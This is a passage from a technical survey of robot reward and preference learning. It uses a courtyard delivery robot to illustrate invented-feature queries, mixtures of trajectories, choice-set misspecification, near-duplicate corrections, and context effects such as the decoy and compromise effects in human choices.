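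Direct synthesis suits controller settings because a robot can run almost any combination of them. Trajectory features are more constrained. If the ideal courtyard question involves a motion with time 2 and jerk 1, the robot can't show it because no such motion exists.

### Asking about motions that don't exist

A robot could still ask about time 2 and jerk 1 by describing the two values to the user instead of showing a motion. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes such questions for tasks where trying things out is slow or dangerous. Its method, EARS, needs no planner or simulator to learn the weights.

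Two language models, one playing a stakeholder in the task and the other a facilitator, first discuss which features matter. They write a small program to measure each feature and guess its likely range. The robot then draws feature values at random from these ranges and pairs them up. It considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect these to be easier to judge.

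For error-free answers, the method chooses questions using a rule similar to a regret rule. For each question, it finds the smallest and largest possible difference in value between the two options, over all weights that fit the answers so far. The question's score is the gap between these extremes, or zero if the same option is better under every remaining set of weights. Doubling the differences in both features doubles the score but does not change which weights each answer would rule out, so the rule tends to select extreme trade-offs even when they reveal nothing more.

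In the courtyard, invented values let the robot put a cut wherever it likes. A user accepts Δj more jerk to save Δt of time if

(1 − w) Δj < w Δt.

To find out whether w is above 0.9, the robot can ask whether the user would accept 9 more units of jerk to save 1 unit of time. The user with w = 0.85 declines and the user with w = 0.95 accepts. If users make no mistakes, seven such questions can narrow the range for w from 0–1 to an interval less than 0.01 wide.

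This question is hard to answer because it comes close to asking for the weights, and few people know what 9 units of jerk feel like. The answers may also be less relevant if the invented values lie far outside what the robot can do, where the user's trade-offs might be different.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about such trajectories. The answers in their tests came from known reward functions or from a language model that had read a description of the goals. They tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and a fleet of autonomous vehicles, using 1,000 error-free or 2,000 noisy answers per task. That is too many to ask of one person, given that people answered only six questions each for CRED.

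When the answers came from the known reward functions, learning from invented trajectories took no more answers than learning from real ones, and often fewer. But the methods differed in other ways too. EARS chose its questions actively and fitted a weighted sum of a few features, while the methods with real trajectories chose pairs at random and trained neural networks. When the answers came from a language model, the results varied. In one insulin task, the rank correlation with the true reward was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function. In one traffic task, the correlation using the language model's answers was close to zero.

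### Comparing mixtures of trajectories

The robot can also create new questions by combining stored trajectories. The user then compares two plans for many deliveries instead of two single deliveries. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove a bound on the number of questions a learner needs if it can construct such comparisons freely.

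They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions and may produce different trajectories on different runs. A policy's features are averages over those runs. In their model, higher values are better, and a "do nothing" policy scores zero on every feature. To apply this to the courtyard, we measure how much time and jerk each trajectory saves compared with a poor reference motion that has time 10 and jerk 10. A saves 9 units of time and 1 of jerk, and D saves 2 of time and 9 of jerk.

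The learner first finds the best policy for each feature alone, here A and D, and asks which the user likes best. The user with w = 0.5 picks D. The learner then compares A with a mixture that uses D for a share α of the deliveries and the reference motion for the rest. It adjusts α until the user can't tell which is better, which happens at about α = 0.91. The savings are then worth the same to the user, so

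0.91 × (9 − 7w) = 1 + 8w,

which gives w = 0.5. With k features, the learner repeats this search for up to k − 1 policies whose features are independent of the first one's and of each other, then solves for all the weights together.

The number of questions is at most on the order of k log(k/ε), where k is the number of features and ε is the smallest difference the user can notice. Doubling the number of features therefore slightly more than doubles this upper bound. Shao and colleagues point out that if the options are instead limited to a given finite set, the number of comparisons can grow in proportion to the size of the set in the worst case.

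The learned policy's loss to the user is also guaranteed to be at most on the order of k^(13/6) ε^(1/3) in the better of two bounds, where ε is the largest difference the user might fail to notice. Halving this bound would require the user to notice differences an eighth as large. The proof assumes that the learner knows exactly how its actions affect the world, that the user's preferences are a weighted sum with no negative weights, and that the user never makes a mistake, except that they may say "indistinguishable" when the difference is at most ε.

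Because people can't easily read a policy, Shao and colleagues show how to replace each one with at most k + 1 trajectories, weighted by percentages so that their average features exactly match the policy's. Mixing stored trajectories in this way also lets a robot ask more questions without any new planning. For example, the courtyard robot can ask the user to choose between ten deliveries that all use B and ten deliveries of which nine use A and one uses D. The average costs are 5 − 3w and 8.2 − 6.5w, which are equal at w = 0.914, so the user with w = 0.85 chooses B and the user with w = 0.95 chooses the mixture.

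It only works if people judge a mixture by its average. In an example from Shao and colleagues, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours the tenth time, while the subway always takes an hour. The car takes 54 minutes on average, so a user who cares only about average time should drive. Someone with a flight to catch would probably take the subway, and the learner's estimate of how much they value time would be wrong.

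### Paying for wider questions

Mixtures and invented feature values take little computing, but people have to imagine things they can't watch in a single run. CRED shows motions the robot could make in the imagined scene, but it needs more planning time. If the robot tries 20 layouts and plans for five weights in each, it needs 100 plans per question, so at three seconds per plan the user waits five minutes. Tung and colleagues list the amount of computing as a limitation and suggest evaluating layouts in parallel.

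Storing trajectories from several scenes before the user arrives is a compromise that takes less computation during learning. With 200 trajectories in each of ten scenes, the robot can choose from 199,000 pairs of trajectories from the same scene. The CRED experiments didn't test a stored set of well-planned trajectories from many scenes, so it is unclear how much of the method's advantage depends on planning during learning.

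Until someone runs that comparison, the robot should use its stored questions first. It should make new ones when it can learn little more from the stored ones and the weights that still fit the user's answers would lead to different driving in scenes it expects to meet. For the user with w = 0.85, the courtyard robot reaches this point after three questions. For the user with w = 0.5, three questions put w between 0.4 and 0.533. F is the better choice across that whole range, so searching for new questions would only delay tomorrow's delivery.

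## What happens when the robot misjudges which options the person was choosing among?

A user's click on one of two trajectories also shows which one they turned down. If the user steers the robot by hand instead, the robot has to infer which options they rejected, and a wrong inference can make it rule out the user's true weights.

Suppose a user with w = 0.7 steers the courtyard robot with a remote control that limits its speed, so they can only produce C or D. For this user, C has a cost of 3.4 and D has a cost of 5.9, so they demonstrate C. A robot that knows about the limit learns only that w is above 0.2. A robot that assumes the user could have driven any of the four trajectories infers that w is between 0.2 and 0.6. It then drives C without asking anything else, although B would have a cost of only 2.9 for this user.

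Allowing for user errors reduces the mistake but doesn't remove it. The table shows the robot's belief after the same demonstration under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, starting from the usual five equally likely weights.

| Weight on time | Best trajectory | Belief, assuming C and D | Belief, assuming all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | D | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | C | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | C | 0.22 | 0.29 |
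| 0.7 | B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.26 | 0.04 |

By assuming that the user rejected A and B, the robot lowers the combined probability of the two highest weights from 51% to 20%.

### Too small, too large or overlapping

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) classifies these mistakes by how the set of options the robot assumes relates to the real set, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in the two sets combined. The examples in the table are for the user with w = 0.7, whose best trajectory is B.

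| Assumed set | Best option open to the person? | Real set | Assumed set in the example | Mean regret in the experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller | Yes | A, B, C, D | B, C | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | B, C | A, B, C, D | −0.04 |
| Overlapping | Yes | A, B | B, C | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | C, D | A, B, C, D | 0.23 |
| Overlapping | No | C, D | B, C | 2.06 |

The table has no sixth row because a smaller assumed set contains only options the person really had, so the best option must have been available to them. The classification also leaves out cases where the person does something the robot assumed was impossible, because the robot can then detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on a safe behaviour.

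The regrets come from simulations in four 20-by-20 grids where some squares were covered in lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their real choice set, and the robot inferred how much they minded lava and long routes. For each row of the table, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid, which gave 24 cases. Regret is how much worse the robot did than if it had known the real set, so it is negative when the mistake helped.

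The median regret was zero in every row. The robot's belief usually did not shift enough to change how well it drove, just as a wrong weight in the courtyard often still leads to the right trajectory. The means differ because of a few bad cases, especially in the last row, where the mean is about nine times the next highest. Half of that mean comes from one case with a regret of 24.7, so the experiment shows that such mistakes can be severe but gives only a rough estimate of their average regret.

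The worst cases happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes. In one example, the person could demonstrate only two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the other poor route. The robot concluded that the person liked both lava and long journeys. If the assumed set had included every route the person could demonstrate, it would have contained at least one worse than their choice. A robot that allows only non-negative weights can't conclude that a user wants more jerk, but it can still conclude that they hardly mind it.

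Random choice sets don't show how the options people really consider differ from those robots assume, so Freedman and colleagues also tested a plausible human habit in a fifth grid, where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Because the person demonstrated a long route through some lava, the robot inferred badly wrong weights, and the regret was 0.67. A robot can therefore learn from demonstrations how much the goal matters only if the user considered stopping somewhere else.

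### Why some mistakes cancel out

The first two means in the table, 0.04 and −0.04, are exact opposites. Freedman and colleagues prove that mistakes cancel out on average if every pair of real and assumed sets is as likely as the same pair swapped, and the person makes the same choice from either set.

An error-free user with w = 0.1 picks D whether they have all four trajectories or only A and D. If they have all four but the robot assumes only A and D, the robot infers that w is below 0.533, takes the average of about 0.27 and drives C, which is 0.5 worse for the user than D. If the user has only A and D but the robot assumes all four, it infers that w is below 0.2 and drives D. It would have driven C if it had known the real set, so the mistake leaves the user 0.5 better off. The loss and gain cancel in the same way for any pair of sets that meets the conditions, so the expected regret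 is zero.

The second condition excludes the users most at risk. Someone with w = 0.5 also picks D from A and D, but would pick C from all four. If they have only A and D and the robot assumes they have all four, it drives D, which has a cost of 4.5, instead of C, which has a cost of 3. The reverse error doesn't offset this, because a user with all four options would demonstrate C, and a robot that assumed only A and D would detect that C was not among them.

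The first condition is also unrealistic for a particular robot, because its designer probably makes the same mistake every time. The theorem therefore gives robot designers little reassurance, though it explains why random mistakes can look harmless when averaged.

### Near-duplicates in the choice set

The robot can also go wrong when its set has the right kinds of options but too many versions of one. If a person likes going left and going right around an obstacle equally, the Boltzmann model gives each route a probability of 0.5. If the designer then adds two routes that are almost the same as the one on the right, the model gives each of the four routes 0.25. The predicted chance of going left has halved, although the person has no meaningfully new option.

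Misjudging the options matters most for demonstrations, where the robot approximates the sum over all feasible trajectories with a sample. With the four courtyard trajectories as the sample and β = 1, a demonstration of C raised the probability of the two weights for which C is best from 40% to 60%. If the sample contains C ten times, the same demonstration raises it only to 47%, because the robot treats the copies as alternatives to the trajectory the user chose. If it contains D ten times instead, the average weight on time rises from 0.40 to 0.53, as though the user had turned down ten different slow motions. A designer can easily produce such samples by accident, because many random weights lead to the same few trajectories, some of which could be counted dozens of times.

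Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each option's score by how crowded its neighbourhood is. With costs and a consistency parameter, their model is

P(user picks P | w) = [exp(−β c(P, w)) / S(P)] / Σ [exp(−β c(Q, w)) / S(Q)],

where the sum runs over every option Q in the choice set. The crowding S(P) adds up the similarity between P and every option, including P itself:

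S(P) = Σ exp(−‖f(P) − f(Q)‖² / 2σ²).

An option with no close neighbours has S = 1. Three identical options each have S = 3, so together they count as one, and the chance of going left returns to 0.5. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two options can be and still count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically by fitting a smooth density to the sampled features. Taken literally, their formula always favours σ = 0 because it counts each trajectory's similarity to itself, and setting σ = 0 turns the model back into Boltzmann. Leaving out this self-similarity when choosing σ avoids the problem.

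With only two options, the correction makes no difference. Similarity is symmetric, so S is the same for both options and cancels out. A robot that learns only from choices between pairs therefore doesn't need LESS.

Bobu and colleagues tested the model by showing people routes across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group saw two extra routes on the right, and 41% chose the left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would choose the left, while LESS predicted 47.5%. LESS was much closer, but the second group had only 37 people, so the true share could be from about 25% to 57%.

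The prediction also depended on how the researchers measured similarity. All four good routes were equally long, so if they had compared length alone, LESS would have treated the four as duplicates and also predicted 23%. They had to count left and right as different, although side wasn't among the criteria they gave people. Similarly, a courtyard robot that compares only time and jerk would treat two mirror-image routes round a fountain as duplicates. It would need to include position when measuring similarity, even if position has no weight in the user's cost.

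Bobu and colleagues had 12 people demonstrate how to carry a coffee mug with a real robot arm, then repeated the inference with different random samples of trajectories. For single demonstrations of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than Boltzmann with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, and about equally consistent results with 300 or more. When the researchers combined all 12 people's demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent with the smallest samples. The people's true weights were unknown, so the test could not show whether either method's estimates were accurate.

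Removing duplicates before learning starts is simpler than using LESS. For exact copies it has the same effect, and it shortens the search for good questions. Removing near-copies requires a cut-off, however, and the result can depend on which motion the robot considers first. Suppose five equally smooth motions take 4, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.6 units of time, and the robot deletes anything within 0.5 of a motion it keeps. It keeps three motions if it starts with the first, but only two if it starts with the second. LESS has no such jumps because its weights change gradually with distance.

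The same problem occurs when people compare answers from language models. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) warns that learning can fail if a question includes several similar answers, for example one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-copies can distort standard reward fitting even when each question shows only two answers. They weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer. In a test with descriptions of Paris and simulated judges, adding near-copies changed the standard method's top-scoring topic from romance to art but barely changed the weighted method's results.

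However, the distortion Procaccia and colleagues describe comes from pooling people with different tastes. For a single user who fits the Boltzmann model, near-copies in pairwise questions waste time but don't bias the estimate. A sensible approach is to delete near-copies from the candidate set, where users could hardly tell them apart anyway, and to use LESS for the sum over a demonstration's alternatives, where a deleted motion might be the one the user chose.

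### Assuming too few options on purpose

If the robot is bound to misjudge the choice set, a designer can still choose whether it assumes too many options or too few. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for too few. In their example, a person wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't steer it well enough to avoid spilling some. The robot concludes that they wanted to spill if it assumes they could have kept the cup level, but that they wanted the cup upright if it compares the demonstration only with clumsier ones, which spill more.

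If a user makes no errors, the trajectory they demonstrate is the best in the real set, so it is also the best in any subset that contains it. A robot that leaves out some of the real options therefore never rules out the true weights. At worst, it assumes that the demonstration was the only option and learns nothing. A robot that adds options the user didn't have can rule out the true weights and become certain of wrong ones, as happened with the user with w = 0.7.

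With noisy choices, the same demonstration can move the estimate in opposite directions, depending on which alternative the robot assumes the user had. Suppose a user wants a smooth ride, but their best joystick demonstration takes 5 units of time and has a jerk of 5. If the robot assumes the alternative was C, which is faster and smoother, the demonstration looks like a mistake whatever the weights. The mistake is smallest for people who care little about jerk, so the average weight on time rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and the robot drives B. If the robot instead assumes the alternative was an equally slow motion with a jerk of 8, the average falls to 0.45 and it drives C.

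To find such alternatives, Jonnavittula and Losey start with what the person did and generate versions that would have taken no more skill:

- a noisy version, with small random changes to the path
- a sparse version, which follows a similar path with less joystick input
- a consistent version, in which the input changes as little as possible

People try to give good demonstrations, so it would take too long for the robot to wait for them to show their alternatives. If someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β = 5, the chance that they flip it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

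Ten students tested the method by steering a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. The robot's estimates were more accurate and its regret was lower than when it assumed that any demonstration was possible or used only the noisy versions. But the researchers had designed all three tasks so that people couldn't show what they wanted, which favours a method that attributes poor demonstrations to the controls. If a skilled user spilled coffee because they were in a hurry, the robot would presumably misread them as careful.

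Freedman and colleagues instead recommend assuming a large set, because it makes their worst class of misjudgment less likely. Their results support this only weakly. The benefit of a larger set was 0.04 when the best option was open to the person, which is well within the margin of error, and a larger set was harmful on average when the best option wasn't open. A set that is truly too small, containing only motions the person could have made, avoids both rows in which the best option was closed to the person. But an attempt to guess a small set might include one motion the person couldn't have made, which can produce the worst class.

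The two papers also report different effects on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too many options makes the robot overconfident, and their simulations show the same effect. Freedman and colleagues found that, when the best option was available to the person, assuming too many made the robot less confident than it should have been. Both effects are possible because the proof requires error-free choices. In the courtyard at β = 1, a demonstration of C leaves 2.10 bits of uncertainty about the five weights if the robot assumes the options were A and C, and 2.12 bits if it assumes all four. With an error-free user, assuming the larger set would have narrowed the range of w from 0.7 to 0.4.

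Research since 2025 has mostly avoided this disagreement. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning (2026)* still specifies a choice set for each kind of feedback. *Supervised Reward Inference (2025)* instead learns from data how people's behaviour relates to what they want, so the designer doesn't have to specify a choice set. It cites a proof that a robot generally can't infer both a person's reward and their way of choosing from behaviour alone, so the extra data is necessary.

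*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) also uses nearby alternatives, but reverses their role by treating them as actions the person may have meant. The robot looks for a simple behaviour that fits within margins around the demonstrated actions. A designer can widen the margins for beginners and narrow them for experts. The method copies behaviour without estimating weights, so it can't predict how the user would trade time against jerk in a new courtyard.

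Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, also avoid guessing the choice set. In their work, a person controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along one axis at a time, and the robot was rewarded for progress towards the goal, regardless of the commands the person had used. The arm finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 when it imitated the person. This method works only for tasks with a clear goal. It also treats all slowness as caused by the joystick, so the robot would move fast even if the person had driven slowly to protect a cake.

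### What showing the options fixes

Letting the user choose between trajectories on a screen removes most of this guesswork, and their skill with a joystick no longer matters.

A user may not have considered every option on the screen. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared it with a cheaper packet infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more. The same problem arises when a user chooses after watching only the first two of four motions.

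Users can also watch both motions and miss the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes questions that are hard because the options are close from questions that are hard because the difference is hidden. The model multiplies the cost difference by an attention factor that varies from question to question. Suppose the user with w = 0.5 compares A and C, whose costs differ by 2, but the jerk barely shows in the animation, so the attention factor is only 0.25. The user then picks C 62% of the time, as if the costs differed by 0.5. A robot that assumes full attention would infer w = 0.65 and drive B.

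More answers to the same question don't help the robot separate attention from cost difference, because the answers depend only on the product of the two. Even if the robot knows the attention factor, it needs about 16 times as many answers when attention falls to a quarter. Xing found in data on perceptual judgements that response times add information about the size of the difference beyond what the choices provide, so a robot might learn something from how long the user hesitates. Making jerk easier to see would be a more direct remedy.

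Showing the user the options also doesn't ensure that they are good. If the difference in cost is the same, the robot can't tell a choice between two excellent motions from a choice between two awful ones. This is harmless if the robot uses the answer only to compare the two motions, but not if it treats the winner as a motion the user approves of, since that assumes the user preferred it to everything else the robot could do. A "neither" button would let the user report that both are bad, but the user would be judging them against a standard the robot can't see, which brings back the problem of the unknown choice set.

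After a demonstration, the robot can check its assumption about which options the user had by showing them the alternative that matters most. Freedman and colleagues suggest verifying the choice set with the person but leave the method to future work. In the courtyard, one question would catch the mistake with the speed-limited remote control. If the robot shows B and C before settling on C, the user with w = 0.7 picks B, and the robot learns that they couldn't drive B in the demonstration.

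## Do people answer as the models assume?

Showing B and C on a screen determines which options the user has, but the robot still needs a model of how the user chooses between them. The Boltzmann choice model assumes that users take every feature into account, that they make mistakes mainly when two costs are close, and that a trajectory's cost doesn't depend on what else is on the screen. Experiments give reasons to doubt all three assumptions, although the evidence against the third comes from studies of shopping rather than robots.

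### Telling the user where to look

Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may watch the laptop carefully and forget about the person beside it. Their demonstrations then mislead the robot about how much distance from people matters, and the robot has to spend its first questions correcting the error. Merker and colleagues have the robot look for such gaps before it asks anything. It sorts the features into three groups and adjusts its starting belief:

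- For features the user taught well, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For features the user neglected, which it detects from their variance in the demonstrations, it discards that evidence and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it assumes a weight near zero. A language model votes ten times on whether each feature matters.

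The robot then chooses questions by information gain, which favours the neglected features. It can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that feature.

Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of one or two neglected features in simulations of two tabletop scenes. Compared with taking the demonstrations at face value, using the adjusted belief increased the robot's reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, occurred after four questions in one of the 20 cases. When the robot wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started out worse.

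In the user study, 12 people answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions. Both the adjusted belief and the explanation significantly increased the reward. Their separate effects were about equal, and using both increased the reward by more than the sum of those effects.

| Starting belief | Explanation | Workload, out of 100 | Mean preference rank, 1 = best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
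| Unadjusted | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Adjusted | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Unadjusted | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Adjusted | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

With an explanation, participants found the questions easier and their purpose clearer, but the differences in preference rank were not significant. The study didn't test whether the robot can work out what a real teacher neglected. The flawed demonstrations came from a simulation and were the same for everyone, and the researchers told the robot which features were neglected.

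Asking a user to focus on one feature can change their answer. Suppose the courtyard robot asks the user with w = 0.5 to compare A and C and to focus on travel time. The user would normally pick C, which has a cost of 3 compared with 5 for A, but if they follow the instruction they pick A because it is faster. If the robot did not account for the instruction when interpreting this answer, it would conclude that w is above 0.7.

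Merker and colleagues avoid this mistake by having the robot treat the answer as about time alone. But anyone who minds slow trips at all would pick A, so the answer gives little information about how much time matters compared with jerk. With the usual five weights and β = 1, each such answer still raises the average weight on time a little. Ten such answers would raise it from 0.5 to 0.76, and the robot would drive B.

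Similarly, in simulations where the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, the reward peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. The answers kept raising the weight on that feature at the expense of the others and gave no information about the right balance. Among the human participants, one was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

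An explanation might also change what people want. Someone who had never worried about the laptop might start worrying when the robot mentions it. The study couldn't detect this because the researchers had given participants objectives to follow.

### How often people contradict themselves

Wilde and colleagues' work on equivalence regions allows either a fixed error rate or one that grows as the options become more similar. They point out that the Boltzmann model depends on the scale of the features. If every time and jerk in the courtyard were ten times as large, the model with β = 1 would predict that the user with w = 0.5 picks C over B 99% of the time instead of 62%, although the two motions would differ by the same proportion. A fixed error rate would not change with the scale.

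The simulated answer accuracies that Wilde and colleagues report for maximum regret can't settle the matter, because a formula produced the answers. Real people have to answer the same question twice. If they pick the option they prefer with probability p each time, independently, their two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

In *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people each compared 105 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving objects, and saw ten of those pairs a second time. The half who used a plain display gave the same answer both times for 79% of the repeated pairs. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to p = 0.88, close to the 0.85 that Wilde and colleagues assume. The Boltzmann model also predicts 0.88 for the user with w = 0.5 choosing between A and C at β = 1.

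The true accuracy is probably below 0.88. If some pairs were harder than others, the average p must be lower than that to produce the same agreement. Repeating questions also doesn't reveal mistakes that a person makes both times, such as overlooking the same collision.

The other half used a system that marked key moments in the videos, showed how unusual each motion's features were, chose the pairs and reminded people to concentrate. They agreed with themselves 89% of the time, which corresponds to p = 0.94, but took about 31 minutes instead of 23. The system changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped. The two groups reported similar confidence in their answers, so confidence may be a poor guide to consistency.

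These averages don't show whether people make more mistakes when the options are close. To find out, researchers could repeat both easy and hard questions. For the user with w = 0.5, a fixed p of 0.85 predicts that repeated answers will agree about 75% of the time, both for A against C and for B against C. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts 79% for A against C and 53% for B against C.

Contradictions between different questions are harder to find. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (*International Journal of Robotics Research*, 2020) reports an evaluation in which 31 people drew traffic rules for a robot on a map of an industrial site. They then answered up to 20 questions, each showing two paths, how long each would take, and which rules it would break. They accepted the robot's alternative to the current path 44% of the time, and all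 but one accepted at least one alternative.

For four of the 31 people, no set of weights could explain all their answers. Far more of the 31 probably made at least one mistake. If people err 12% of the time, as the first *FARPLS* group may have done, only about 8% would answer 20 questions without an error.

The robot tries to ask questions whose answers it can't predict, so either answer fits some of the remaining weights. Most errors therefore go unnoticed, as the missing flower-bed feature did. In the path study, contradictions could appear only when the robot combined answers about different start and goal locations.

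Some inconsistency in people's feedback comes from the display rather than the person. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* found that its 31 participants were more confident in their evaluations in virtual reality than with either flat display, and that the consistency of their preferences differed significantly between displays. A robot that treated these differences as random error would not account for people being able to judge some features better on one display than another.

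Consistency also depends on what people have to judge. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people scored 200 robot-navigation scenes twice. Their first and second scores agreed almost perfectly on one question but generally less well on another, which also involved how efficiently the robot should reach its goal.

Repeating questions can help a robot decide how much to trust a user's answers. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about robot actions, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for each participant and gives less weight to people whose answers change. A courtyard robot could use repeats to set p, but ten repeats give only a rough estimate. Seven matching answers out of ten imply p = 0.82, and nine imply p = 0.95. A robot that can ask only ten questions would do better to take p from earlier users, especially since small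 errors in p made little difference in the simulations with equivalence regions.

### How other options change a choice

Even a careful user's judgment of a trajectory may depend on which others are shown with it. Suppose a user with w = 0.65 is choosing between B, with a cost of 3.05, and C, with a cost of 3.3, so B is slightly better for them. The robot then adds X, with time 5 and jerk 3. X is slower and jerkier than C, so nobody should want it. Compared with B, X is slower but smoother.

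In the attraction effect, also called the decoy effect, an option like X makes C more appealing. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced the standard experiment in 1982. As *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes it, one group chooses between two comparable products, and another group chooses from the same two plus a decoy that is worse than one of them in every respect but at least as good as the other in some respect. The effect occurs if people favour one product without the decoy and the other with it. According to *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), later experiments found the effect in people choosing cars, beer and apartments, and in female frogs choosing between males by their calls.

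In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, an option becomes more appealing when it lies between two extremes. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) gives the example of price and quality. Shoppers who choose the cheaper of two products may switch to the better one when a third product, even better and more expensive, is added. In the courtyard, C is the middle option among B, C and D, and B is the middle option among A, B and C. The same user might therefore pick C from the first set and B from the second. A robot with the error-free model would conclude that w is below 0.6 from the first choice and above 0.6 from the second.

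The Boltzmann model can't reproduce either effect. The ratio between its probabilities of picking C and B depends only on the costs of those two options, so adding another option doesn't change the ratio. At β = 1, the model predicts that the user with w = 0.65 picks C 44% of the time when only B and C are available, and that this share falls to 38% when X is added.

Other models that give each option its own value, however noisy, can't make C more popular either. Whatever values the user has in mind when choosing, C can win against B and X only if it beats B. It would then have won without X too, so adding X can't increase C's share. Economists call this property regularity, and it also rules out a compromise effect strong enough to raise the middle option's share.

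*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) shows that the two effects may need different explanations. In one of its models, people give each option credit for its rank on each feature, then average the credits, weighting each feature by the attention it gets. With three options, first, second and third place earn credits in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. Suppose the user pays equal attention to time and jerk, and B is better on time while C is better on jerk. B and C tie when only those two are shown. Adding X pushes B into third place on jerk but leaves C's ranks unchanged, so C leads B by 5 credits to 4.

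This model can't produce the compromise effect. If the robot shows B, C and D, C comes second on both features and its total is always halfway between those of B and D, so it can't beat both, however the user divides their attention. For a similar reason, N could never beat both B and C on a weighted sum.

### A model that includes the neighbours

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, propose a model that can represent both effects. It starts with an option's own value and adds adjustments for the other options shown. Written with costs, the cost of option j in a choice set S is

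c_j(S) = c_j + Σ a_j(k) + Σ a_j(k, l) + …,

where the first sum runs over every other option k in the set, the second over every pair of other options, and so on. The usual Boltzmann formula then turns these adjusted costs into choice probabilities. In the attraction effect, a_C(X) is negative because X makes C look better. In the compromise effect, a_C(B, D) is negative because it takes both extremes to make C the middle option. A positive adjustment can represent the near-duplicate problem, in which similar options take choices from each other.

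If adding X lowers C's cost by 0.5 for the user with w = 0.65, C's share rises from 44% to 50% and B's falls from 56% to 39%.

Zhang and colleagues compute the adjustments with a neural network rather than storing one for every combination of options. The network turns each option's features into a list of numbers, averages these lists to summarise the set, and uses the summary to adjust each option's numbers. In the basic version, one round captures how each of the other options influences an option on its own, and each further round lets one more option contribute to a joint effect, so a designer can limit how complicated the effects may be. For a set of shopping trips in San Francisco, allowing for the joint effects of at most two other options fitted the data almost as well as allowing for those of all the others.

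Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on 81,086 trips in London, for which people chose between walking, cycling, public transport and driving. On held-out trips, DeepHalo gave the option people chose a typical probability of 53%, compared with 42% for a simple model with fixed values. But a more flexible neural network that ignores context reached 51%, so most of the gain over the simple model didn't require context effects.

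A robot couldn't train such a network from ten answers. A designer would have to learn the adjustments from many people's answers first, then have the robot learn only the new user's weights. Some of the questions put to those people would have to add a third option to B and C. If people only choose between B and C, the model can't separate the difference between the two options' own costs from the effect each option has on the other.

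Nobody appears to have published a test of the attraction or compromise effect with robot trajectories. The effects may be weaker for motions than for products, because a shopper can compare two prices directly, while a user has to judge jerk from an animation. In a simple test, one group would choose between B and C, and another would choose from B, C and X. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with D in place of X.

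### What two-option questions leave open

A robot that shows only two trajectories at a time avoids putting a decoy or a second extreme on the screen. A single choice among all four courtyard trajectories can carry more information, but showing them together would give B and C an unfair advantage because they lie between A and D.

However, users remember earlier questions. The shaky version of A, which was useful for learning the weights, is also a decoy for A, and a user who has just watched it may like A more in the next question. Something similar could happen when the robot keeps the winner of each question on the screen. If the user chooses C over D and then compares C with B, they may favor C because they have seen that it lies between two extremes.

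People's standards may also develop as they answer. Almost half the participants in the traffic-rule study wanted to change their rules during the questions. They may only have learned how the rules affected the robot's routes, but either way, their early answers may not reflect what they wanted at the end. *FARPLS* first shows users motions from every group of similar trajectories so that they can form criteria before comparing finer details. Those criteria could then depend on which motions they see first.

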